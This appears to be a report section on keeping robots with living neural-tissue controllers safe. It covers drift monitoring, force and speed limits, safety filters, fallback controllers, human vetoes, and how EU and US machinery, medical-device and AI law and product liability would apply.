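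A short check may also overestimate how strongly the tissue responds. In the week-long organoid experiment, one organoid's first response of the day fell by about a quarter between day 1 and day 7, from roughly 50,000 to 37,000 spikes, while its average response to the day's ten stimuli fell by nearly three quarters, from 32,000 to 8,500. In the other repeatedly stimulated organoid, the first response fell by about 9% and the average by 30%. A technician who gave only one or two stimuli each morning could have missed most of the decline.

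A better check would imitate the busiest few minutes of the robot's work, with stimuli at the same rate. It would still measure the controller only at the start of the shift, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends monitoring throughout operation rather than relying on a start-up check. For a living controller, this could mean sending a few known test inputs during natural pauses in the work and comparing the responses with those from the start of the shift.

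## Limits placed outside the living controller

Engineers can limit what a robot does with a living controller's commands, even if tests can't establish how the controller will behave next month. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this approach as restricting a learning controller's authority instead of verifying the controller. Researchers have tested such limits mainly on conventional robots, so it is an inference that they would work with living tissue. The inference is fairly strong, because a limit on a motor works the same way whatever produced the command.

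### Weak motors and caps

The most dependable limit is a motor too weak to injure anyone, because no command can make it exceed its maximum force. Mechanical end stops likewise restrict the workspace, and low gearing restricts speed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 0.2 m/s has a twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 1 m/s.

Caps set in software are easier to adjust, but they fail if the software does. In *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks* (2026), each motor could produce up to 25 newton-metres of torque, and the researchers limited it to 22 for safety and to control heat. If that cap had failed, the motors could have applied at most 14% more torque.

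A cap on the commanded force doesn't fully limit the force on a patient, because the patient may move. *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization* (2026) describes a robot that pressed a probe against a mannequin while a syringe pushed the surface outwards. With a target of 4 newtons, four of five injections drove the force past the 5-newton limit. The robot retreated each time, but the force stayed above the limit for 0.12 to 1.19 seconds. With lower targets, the force never reached the 4.5-newton warning level.

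Engineers can also limit energy over time. The arm exoskeleton in *ATP* (2026) has an "energy tank", a running account of energy kept in software. When the tank is empty, the exoskeleton stops assisting the wearer and compensates only for its own mechanics and cable friction until the wearer's movements refill the tank. A similar limit might restrain a drifting culture whose commands were each only slightly too strong.

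All these limits make a robot somewhat less useful. One too weak to hurt a patient is probably too weak to lift one. Force caps also protect people less when the robot holds something sharp, since a scalpel can cut with a force that would be harmless from a padded arm.

### A safety filter, step by step

A safety filter lets a robot be strong and fast when nobody is near. It sits between the decoder and the motors and repeats these steps many times a second:

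1. It estimates the robot's state, such as its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person.
2. It calculates where the proposed command would take the robot, and checks whether the result lies in the safe set.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it substitutes the closest command that would keep the robot in the safe set.
4. If it can't find one, a fallback controller takes over.

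The safe set has to exclude collisions and any state from which a collision can no longer be avoided. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action can break no rule now and still make failure unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s towards a person 10 centimetres away hasn't touched anyone, but it can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². The stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed, v, at 10 centimetres:

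0.2v + v²/4 = 0.1, so v ≈ 0.35 m/s

If the decoder requests 1 m/s, the filter sends 0.35. The calculation doesn't depend on the state of the tissue, so drift in the tissue can't make it out of date. Filters for human users can work the same way. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes one for racing drivers that changes their actions as little as possible and has no explicit model of their intentions.

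The person in the example stands still, but machinery standards use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). At that speed a person covers 32 centimetres during the robot's reaction time, so from 10 centimetres away they would walk into even a stationary robot. From half a metre, the robot could safely move at 1.07 m/s towards someone standing still, but at only 0.17 m/s towards someone walking towards it. Therapists and surgical assistants work closer than that, so they also need limits on force.

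### The barrier condition

A filter that acts only at the last moment has to brake hard. Many filters instead slow the robot gradually by using a control barrier function, h, which must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h is a safety margin calculated from the robot's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The margin's rate of change over time is dh/dt, which is negative when the margin shrinks. The designer chooses α (alpha), a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink relative to its current size.

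For a simple case, let h be the distance to a person standing still and α be 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres, and 1 centimetre per second from 1 centimetre. It covers at most 63% of the remaining distance each second, so in theory it never reaches the person. The condition doesn't restrict moving away, and the filter can remove the part of a movement towards the person and keep the sideways part.

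A larger α lets the robot work faster near people. With α = 3.5, it could move at up to 0.35 m/s when 10 centimetres from a person, the same limit as before. But the rule would also allow 3.5 m/s at one metre, and at that speed the robot would need almost 3.8 metres to stop. The designer must therefore also cap the speed or include the braking distance in h.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

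The usual design for the handover is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller, a simpler one designed to keep the machine stable and safe, and a decision module that switches between them. In a robot with living tissue, the tissue would be part of the high-performance controller. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

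The fallback doesn't have to finish the task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a predefined roll and pull.

Engineers normally verify the fallback controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced this verification with checks during operation, which use no internal information about either controller. They proved that the design is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The design suits living tissue because an electrode array records only part of what happens inside the tissue.

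The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the main controller gets only as much freedom as the certified part of the fallback's region allows. If engineers have proved that the fallback works up to 0.2 m/s, the robot must stay below that speed even if its brakes could cope with 0.35. Slow switching also lowers the safe speed. An extra tenth of a second reduces it from 0.35 to 0.27 m/s at 10 centimetres.

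Switching back to the culture is harder. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback stays in control permanently in the traditional design. Their version retrains an artificial neural network after an unsafe command and then returns control to it. With a culture, nobody could be sure that retraining had corrected the fault, and the tissue would keep changing while the fallback was in control. A cautious designer would therefore test the culture again before returning control. *Physical AI* adds that the rules for returning control should prevent excessive switching, which could make a robot jerky and hard to predict.

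### Results on real robots

Three studies from late 2026 tested safety filters on physical robots. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a humanoid robot walked towards a goal with a bin in its way. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a small arm that had to place objects without touching a nearby bottle or box. The arm's proposed commands came from an AI model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

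In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a person control a humanoid robot through a virtual-reality headset. In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to work one wall switch and then deliberately moved the robot's tool towards the switch beside it. The switches carried no current.

| Test | Unwanted contact, no filter | Unwanted contact, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
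| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking, laser scanner and camera | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Walking, camera only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Arm placing objects | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Working a switch | not tested | 0 of 12 | not tested | 10 of 12 |

The walking results exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers put the bin where they expected the unfiltered robot to hit it. The arm results give a better idea of the trade-off. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard much less often but completed two fewer tasks out of 16.

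In Agarwal's simulations with moving hazards, the filter cut collisions from 66% to 27% of runs, while task completion fell only slightly, from 63% to 61%. The filter's drawback was clearer when the hazards stood still, as the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 22%.

The filter on the switching robot changed the operator's commands in 8% of control cycles when the robot stood in one place and in 27% when it stood in another. The tool started closer to the wrong switch in the second position, which probably explains the difference. Both failed tasks came after the operator had changed targets, and the operator attributed the failures to the tool's limited reach. In one round the arm froze for 61 seconds because the tool had moved past the edge of the mapped switch, where the filter could no longer calculate a valid limit. The arm stayed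 still until the operator requested a manual return.

These samples are small. Even with no contact with the wrong switch in twelve rounds, the true contact rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The filters greatly reduced harm in these tests, but a robot that hits someone in one walk out of ten is far from safe enough for a hospital.

### Errors in sensors and models

A filter protects people only if its estimate of their position is accurate. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 0.35 m/s could just stop within 10 centimetres. If its sensor overestimated the distance to a person by 3 centimetres, the robot would hit them at almost full speed, because it travels about 7 centimetres before the brakes come on. If worn brakes slowed it at only 1 m/s², it would need 13 centimetres to stop.

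Agarwal measured the effect of such errors in simulated runs where the hazard moved 30 centimetres. The arm disturbed the hazard in 30% of runs when the filter kept using the hazard's original position, 22% when a camera tracked it, and 18% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and movement. Some of the collisions that remained with exact data may have come from the filter's approximate model of how the arm moves, or from the elbow and upper arm, which the filter didn't guard.

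The system also guarded the wrong object in six of 624 runs. If the filter couldn't find a safe command, it sent the original one. That kept the experiment going, but on a robot with a living controller it would give the tissue full control just when the filter had found no safe command. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for this case among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date state estimates and justified limits on their error.

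Filters that contain learned components need realistic training too. The camera-only walking filter allowed eight collisions in ten trials before the researchers adjusted it with data from the real robot. Engineers can correct such errors with ordinary methods because they can copy the filter, freeze it and test it again.

### Permitted but wrong

A filter can enforce a distance, but it can't detect whether the robot is doing the right task. The switching filter kept the tool away from whichever switch the operator hadn't chosen, so if the operator had chosen the wrong switch, the filter would have kept the tool away from the correct one. A living controller could likewise make a wrong turn at a safe speed, or point a camera away from a survivor without breaking any rule about movement.

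Surgery is especially difficult because the robot has to touch and cut the patient. Liu and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem, in which a robot hand had to press a button. When the filter allowed any part of the hand to touch the button and its guard, the middle finger pressed on the guard with 8 to 9 newtons in the three runs designed to provoke this. When the filter allowed only the tip of the index finger to touch the button, the hand completed all nine runs without unwanted contact.

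A surgical filter would need similarly precise permissions, such as which instrument may touch which tissue and when. It would also need a map of the anatomy that is updated as the patient's breathing moves the tissue. In the button simulation, turning the panel by 5 degrees without updating the map made the finger miss. That error did no harm, but a surgical filter with an outdated map might let a blade cut an artery.

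### When stopping is dangerous

Conventional machine safety often relies on cutting the power. Ding and colleagues explain that this fails for a walking robot because it falls over without power. It has to keep balancing after it stops walking, so its safe state depends on working software. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot may have to finish the step first.

In tests by Ding and colleagues, a humanoid took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving. With the delays in sensing and communication, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, more than half the length of the robot's three-metre work area. The researchers also interrupted communication with the robot 12 times, and it came to a balanced standstill each time. They don't claim that the whole system meets the safety standards, because nobody has established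 how often its balancing software fails.

Surgery and rescue would need fallbacks designed for each task. A surgical robot might hold its instrument still at first, then let the surgeon withdraw it by hand, but holding still would be wrong if the patient moved. A stretcher robot could lower its load slowly, but in a collapsing building it might be safer to keep walking to the exit. These examples come from engineering judgement rather than trials, but they suggest that a single rule, such as "if in doubt, stop", is not enough.

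The fallback also has to work without the tissue. If the culture normally guides the robot through rubble, conventional software must have enough data about the surroundings to steer the robot out.

### Giving the tissue fewer decisions

A designer can let the tissue choose among a few actions and have conventional software control the movements. Existing experiments do this to some extent, since the cultures in Li and colleagues' robot and in the grid-navigation study each had only three options. Engineers can test three movements far more thoroughly than every possible motor command.

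A controller limited to a few choices can still make the wrong one. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided…* (Crea, Nann and colleagues, 2018), people used brain or eye signals to trigger movements such as reaching for a cup, and a camera-guided exoskeleton carried them out. The false-alarm rate was 17% with brain signals and 6% with eye signals, so the exoskeleton might perform a movement perfectly when the wearer didn't want it.

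This limit also reduces what the tissue can contribute. A culture that only chooses a destination can learn better routes but not a gentler grip. That may be a worthwhile trade-off if, as Kagan says, choosing where and when to act is the open problem in robotics.

Another option is to pause the training feedback while the robot works near people. This prevents the changes that training pulses cause, but not the spontaneous changes that Zhou and colleagues include in their model. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* reports that most of the individual synapses tracked between rat neurons changed considerably in size over hours and days. Blocking the network's activity didn't stop these changes. *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* cites similar findings from several other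 experiments and questions the common assumption that synapses keep their properties unless something drives them to change.

Pausing feedback means giving up new learning, and it doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. The encoder's pulses would continue during the pause, since the robot needs them to operate, and they can also change synapses. The culture could also lose what it had learned, as the pole-balancing organoids did within 45 minutes.

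### Confirmations and vetoes

The robot could wait for a person to confirm any action that can't be undone, such as an injection or a cut. This leaves the tissue free to adapt in everything else. But the cockroach injection trials showed that the timing of the confirmation matters, because two insects turned in the seconds between the operator's command and the launch. A safer design would measure the aim again just before the action and cancel if it had changed.

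Frequent confirmations would slow the robot down. If each one took three seconds and the robot needed one every ten seconds, the operator would spend nearly a third of the time approving actions. The operator might also start approving actions without looking. It makes sense to reserve confirmations for a few serious actions, such as reporting that a space contains no survivors.

With a veto, the robot acts unless someone stops it. In 2017, researchers proposed in *Science* that every semi-autonomous brain-controlled robot should have a veto. According to Medical Xpress' *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?* (2017), they argued that a person might be negligent for picking up a baby with a robot that had no reliable override. Their proposal concerned devices controlled by the user's own brain, but the reasoning also applies to robots controlled by tissue in a dish.

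Experiments with hand exoskeletons show that a veto can reduce unwanted movement. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, participants were supposed to keep the hand from closing when a red square appeared. The hand broke the safety limit in 46% of these periods when only brain signals controlled it, and in 10% when eye movements also contributed to control.

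Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, measured how quickly people could use a short sideways glance to stop an on-screen hand from closing. The hand took two seconds to close. On average, eight healthy people stopped it in 0.92 seconds, and four people paralysed in all four limbs stopped it in 0.78 seconds. One of the paralysed participants sometimes took longer than two seconds.

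The participants responded to an instruction to stop, so these times don't include the time needed to notice a problem. Even with a reaction this quick, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about half a metre, so a veto suits slow actions, but fast ones still need an automatic filter.

Both experiments used eye movements for the veto, so a misread brain signal didn't disable it. An emergency stop on a robot with a living controller should be just as independent, reaching the fallback controller without going through the culture or its decoder. Designers should also consider what the robot does after a veto. In the system tested by Nann and colleagues, a short glance also opened a closed hand, which would be unsafe if the hand were holding a baby.

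### How much adaptation remains useful

In theory, a safety filter needn't reduce a learning controller's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof for software that learns by trial and error behind a filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. The proof shows that such software can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller. In simulations, the filtered software had no safety violations during training, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered software.

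The proof assumes a perfect filter, an environment whose rules don't change and a learning method that settles on a good solution. Living tissue doesn't meet at least the last assumption, since some of the navigating cultures got worse with training. Real filters are also more restrictive than the perfect one, because they have to allow for sensor errors.

Filtering could also train the tissue to produce unsafe commands. Suppose a culture's output tells the robot to move quickly towards a person, the filter slows it down, and the robot then completes its task. If the culture receives orderly feedback for this, its connections may come to favour the unsafe command. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only the learner and filter working together. The robot would then be more dangerous if the filter failed or someone loosened it. Oh and colleagues also describe earlier work in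 which controllers that took no account of their filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the machine oscillate.

A designer could withhold feedback whenever the filter changes a command, but this would reduce training. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of the arm's control steps. If a culture's commands needed correcting as often, the culture would lose about a quarter of its feedback, much of it from situations close to people or obstacles, where choosing the right command matters most.

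A capable fallback also weakens the case for using tissue. In the grid-navigation task, a fallback that followed the three fixed rules could have completed the task alone. The tissue is worth its added risk only if it does something useful that the fallback can't.

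## What safety law requires of a controller that changes

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a powered arm exoskeleton for stroke patients. A culture of neurons selects each exercise movement and its timing, ordinary motors perform the movement, and a conventional safety filter checks each command. A therapist sits within reach. The company must show that the robot is safe, even though its controller will keep changing after the tests.

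No regulator or court is known to have ruled on such a product, so most of the answers below are inferences from laws that legislators wrote for other machines. For each law, the company needs to know whether it covers living tissue, whether the robot may change after approval, and who has to monitor it in use. In December 2026 the likely answers are:

| Law | Covers the living controller? | Allows change after approval? | Who monitors the robot? |
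| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU medical-device law | Probably not | Important changes need fresh approval | The manufacturer, if the law applied |
| EU machinery law | Probably | Yes, if the change can't create a hazard | Mainly the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Yes, for changes defined in advance | The provider, if the system is high-risk, from August 2028 |
| US device law | Probably | Yes, for changes in an agreed plan | The manufacturer, while hospitals report certain events |

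### EU medical-device law

The Medical Device Regulation (European Union, 2017) excludes products that contain "viable biological material or viable organisms", meaning living ones, to achieve or support their purpose. It therefore appears to exclude an exoskeleton with a living neural controller, even one that treats patients.

Training slides from BSI, a company that assesses devices for EU approval, list this general exclusion with two others, one for products containing living animal cells and one for many products containing human cells. Rat neurons would fall under the animal exclusion. The exclusion for human cells refers to a directive on tissue meant for use in patients, and that directive may not cover a culture that stays in a box. If it doesn't, the general exclusion would probably apply.

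The company could try to sell the exoskeleton and the culture separately. It is technically possible to house them apart, since the neurons that directed Cortical Labs' robot dog were in a box a few metres away. But a regulator would probably ask whether the exoskeleton can do its job without the culture, and if it can't, the two look like one product.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical-device rules. It was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it in March, and it was still at first reading in November, according to BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, a page from an automated legislation tracker.

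### The Machinery Regulation

If medical-device law doesn't apply, machinery law probably does. The Machinery Directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. More specific EU laws take precedence over the new regulation, but only for the risks they cover, so a law that excludes the exoskeleton doesn't override it.

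The Regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. The exoskeleton meets this definition because motors drive it, whatever controls them. A cyborg cockroach probably doesn't, because its own legs move it. The Regulation also exempts machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which would cover most of the robots controlled by neuron cultures built so far.

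Several requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a term that the Regulation doesn't define. "Logic" isn't limited to software, so the term could plausibly include a culture. Other requirements apply to every machine. Together, they would oblige the company to design the exoskeleton so that:

- it never acts outside its defined task and movement space
- its settings can't change in an uncontrolled way that could create a hazard
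- someone can correct it at any time to keep it safe
- it tells the operator, where relevant, what it is going to do and why
- the operator doesn't have to monitor it with lengthy concentration.

A culture's synapses change in an uncontrolled way. The company would therefore have to show that no such change could create a hazard, most plausibly by relying on weak motors and the safety filter. Nobody can restore a culture to an earlier state, so correcting the robot would probably mean switching to a fallback controller. A screen could show the robot's next movement before it began, but nobody could explain why the culture's activity led to that movement. The company couldn't rely on the therapist to watch all day for drift.

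Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that can't meet a requirement with current technology must come as close as possible. This gives the company room to negotiate about the explanation, but wouldn't excuse it from using a safety filter that already exists.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Drift is usually unintended, but a company would have a weak case for leaving it out on that ground, because the same annex requires protection throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, and published experiments have made drift foreseeable.

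The rules on modification fit living controllers less well. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures. According to the European Union's introduction to the Machinery Regulation, the person who makes such a change must have the machine's conformity assessed again. Drift in a culture wouldn't count, because no person makes the change. A replacement culture wouldn't count either if the manufacturer had planned for replacements, although it might respond quite differently from the one tested.

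Manufacturers must also ensure that later copies of a product comply with the rules, and test samples where the risks justify it. They must correct or recall unsafe products and report them to the authorities. Records of safety-related decisions by software must be available for a year, but this duty doesn't clearly cover records of the tissue's activity.

### The AI Act

The AI Act applies to "machine-based" systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats biological systems as machine-based "so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether living tissue qualifies.

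The guidelines also describe adaptive systems as ones that may give different results for the same inputs after they have changed in use. Drift has the same effect, but the guidelines attribute the change to self-learning. A system doesn't have to adapt to count as AI.

The inference test is harder to apply. It requires an AI technique, such as machine learning, and excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A readout fitted to labelled examples would probably pass, because the guidelines list such fitting as machine learning. In the grid-navigation study, however, the encoder and decoder followed fixed rules, and only the tissue learned. The training pulses resembled reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, but no authority has decided whether changes in synapses count as an AI technique.

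The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms the later date for medical devices.

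The Omnibus also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, including rules on monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents. Until then, if the exoskeleton counts as an AI system at all, the hospital's clearest duty under the AI Act is to help its staff understand AI.

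### How the robot could escape outside checks

An ordinary powered exoskeleton for patients would normally need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products. Replacing its computer with living tissue could remove that check:

1. The exoskeleton contains living cells, so medical-device law excludes it.
2. It therefore falls under machinery law.
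3. The strictest machinery procedure covers self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The culture only chooses movements, and a conventional filter provides the protection, so the company may be able to assess the robot itself.
4. A system built into a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs an outside assessment. If the exoskeleton doesn't need one, the high-risk rules don't apply, and neither do the matching machinery rules due in 2028.

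Each step is an inference that regulators could reject, and national law might fill the gap. If neither happens, the less familiar controller would, oddly, face less outside scrutiny than the familiar one.

The AI Act's new definition of a safety component could include the neural culture, because it covers any component whose failure endangers people, even one with no protective function. This wouldn't close the gap by itself, because the exoskeleton would still need to meet the separate condition about outside assessment.

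### Planned changes and spontaneous ones

Regulators already have a method for approving devices that change. In the US, a manufacturer can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA and then make the listed changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should include a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its effects. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, such plans can apply to medical devices generally, but manufacturers have used them more often for software.

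US law has no obvious equivalent of the EU's exclusion for living material. The FDA would therefore probably treat the exoskeleton as a device and might also involve its specialists in biological products, though this too is an inference.

The proposed EU revision would introduce similar plans. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) describes three groups of changes: those a manufacturer could make without reporting them, those it would only have to report, and those that would need prior approval. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* adds that manufacturers would have 30 days to report serious incidents instead of 15. If a controller drifted and caused such an incident, other hospitals could go on using similar cultures for two more weeks before hearing of it.

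A change plan works for software because an engineer decides when to make the change, tests the new version before release and can restore the old one. None of this is true when a neural culture changes spontaneously, and the direction of the change may also be unknown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan lets a technician refit the decoder every morning if the new version gets at least 95% of its test inputs right. At 8 a.m. it scores exactly 95%, but the tissue then drifts and accuracy falls by one percentage point an hour. By 4 p.m. accuracy is 87%, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 13% even though the technician followed the plan exactly.

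A plan could cover some biological changes, such as replacing a culture or adjusting the stimulation strength, because a person decides to make them. For drift, the company could propose limits instead of a list of changes. The exoskeleton might use the culture only while the culture's responses to test inputs stayed within the range from the safety trials, and switch to the fallback controller when they didn't. Regulators would then approve a range of behaviour and the monitor that enforces it.

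Such a plan would depend on how well the monitor works, and a short daily check or a single measurement can miss drift. The company would need evidence that the robot stays safe throughout the permitted range and in the time between a change and its detection.

### Technical standards

Technical standards turn broad legal duties into specific tests. They are usually voluntary, but under EU law a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

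IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotic surgical equipment, IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO 14971 sets out how to manage the risks of medical devices. The exoskeleton's maker could use these standards for the motors, the electrical parts and much of the risk assessment. But the robot standards were written for conventional controllers, so the maker would probably have to devise its own tests for drift and for differences between neural cultures, then persuade an assessor that the tests were adequate.

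### The 2024 proposal for biohybrid robots

Some researchers want a framework made for robots with living parts. Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, use "biohybrid" for robots that combine engineered components with living ones, such as muscles, sensory cells and neurons. They found 1,648 publications on such robots. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title or abstract, and only five of those were relevant.

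Their most relevant argument for product approval is that two biohybrid robots made by the same process are "not guaranteed to be even nominally identical", because biologists have no laws that predict exactly how living cells will interact. Kim and colleagues' four types of culture, all prepared in the same way, support this point. A regulator who tests one ordinary exoskeleton can assume that the next will be nearly the same, but cannot assume this of exoskeletons that each contain a different culture.

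Mestre and colleagues reach their proposal through three imagined cases: robots made with invertebrate tissue that clean the ocean but enter the food chain, artificial arms with animal muscle that only the rich can afford, and household robots that might be able to feel pain. They examine these cases through four ethical theories and derive six needs for a governance framework:

- risk assessments that weigh benefits and dangers in each area of use
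- attention to social justice and environmental damage
- scientists who work for the common good and follow accepted ethical standards
- discussion across disciplines about the moral status of the robots
- participation by the people whom the technology affects
- better public understanding of the technology.

They also recommend ethics statements in research papers, changes to the committees that review experiments, and international coordination. They suggest that regulation might include compulsory ethical impact assessments and clear accountability for harm.

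The proposal is much less detailed than the machinery rules. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, a test for drift or a procedure for replacing tissue, and none of its three cases is about a machine injuring its operator. Its call for risk assessment would matter most before a product existed, when researchers choose which uses to pursue. The exoskeleton's maker would need more specific rules by the time it applied for approval.

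### Special rules or adapted ones

The strongest reason for special rules is that the product can fall outside existing categories altogether, and it is probably excluded from medical-device law. Existing rules also assume that a person makes each change and that one copy of a product is representative of the next. Mestre and colleagues add that ordinary robot regulation does not cover questions about the moral status of living components.

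Most of the danger to the therapist, however, comes from motors, speed and force, which machinery law already regulates. Legislators writing a separate law would have to define a living controller before any product was on sale. Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and a new law for a much smaller field could meet the same problem. Mestre and colleagues accept that regulators can start from existing rules, and one of them had earlier suggested using synthetic-biology policies until the field develops.

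EU legislators could extend medical-device law to robots with living controllers when the tissue never enters the patient. The Commission could also add robots with living controllers to the machinery categories that face the strictest assessment, without waiting for a new law. It may add a category that poses a serious risk if, for example, there are no suitable standards or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. Living controllers in powerful robots would probably meet those conditions. But the Commission must also consider at least four years of accident data, which do not exist for living controllers.

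Adapting the existing laws looks like the better choice for operator safety. It would keep the rules on motors, stopping and incident reporting, and add a test for each culture and limits on drift. The origin of human tissue and the possible welfare of organoids need separate rules, because a robot can be safe for its operator and still raise both issues.

### Who would be liable for an injury

If a living controller injured someone, several organisations could blame one another. In *Is OI the New AI?*, a post on a Harvard law blog, Iyer points out that computing with organoids involves extra parties who obtain the tissue, grow the organoids and control their stimulation. It is unclear which of them an injured person should sue.

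Suppose the heater in the culture's enclosure fails overnight. The next morning the exoskeleton starts a movement while the therapist is adjusting a strap, and breaks the therapist's finger. The table lists arguments each party might face, inferred from ordinary principles of negligence and product liability.

| Party | Argument for liability | Likely defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue supplier | It supplied a faulty culture or enclosure | Both met the specification on delivery |
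| Robot maker | The robot should have stayed safe when the tissue changed | The hospital ignored the instructions |
| Hospital | It skipped a check or ignored a temperature alarm | The required check couldn't detect the fault |
| Operator | The therapist reached in before pausing the robot | The robot gave no sign that anything was wrong |

The robot maker would probably be the main target of a claim, because it chose to use living tissue and designed the protection around it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, strengthens the case against the maker. It requires courts deciding whether a product was defective to consider its ability to keep learning. The maker could argue that the culture was sound at delivery and changed later for reasons outside the maker's control. No court has decided whether spontaneous drift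 would support that defence.

Renting the tissue would make responsibility harder to divide. *Brains in a Dish* (Marshall, 2025) describes companies that sell subscriptions to living neural processors, one starting at $1,000 a month. If the exoskeleton used such a service, the supplier would control the culture's daily feeding and temperature, and the hospital might never see the culture. The robot maker would still have to plan for a lost connection, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't allow a communication failure to create a hazard.

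A hospital can also take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that bought an exoskeleton, a culture and a decoder separately and put them together could therefore be responsible for the whole robot. If it replaced the approved culture with one from another supplier, that might also count as a substantial modification.

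Under the Regulation, operators include people who clean, adjust or maintain a machine. The technician who feeds the culture would therefore be an operator, although the therapist is more likely to be hurt. Blaming either would be hard to justify if the robot had given them no way to detect the change.

Getting evidence could be the hardest problem for an injured person. Investigators can preserve a computer's memory after an accident, but a culture keeps changing and may die before anyone examines it. The hospital's contracts could require the supplier and robot maker to record temperatures, feedings, stimuli, responses and decoder versions, and could specify who must keep the records. Without these records, investigators might be unable to establish whether the heater, the tissue or the software caused the therapist's injury.
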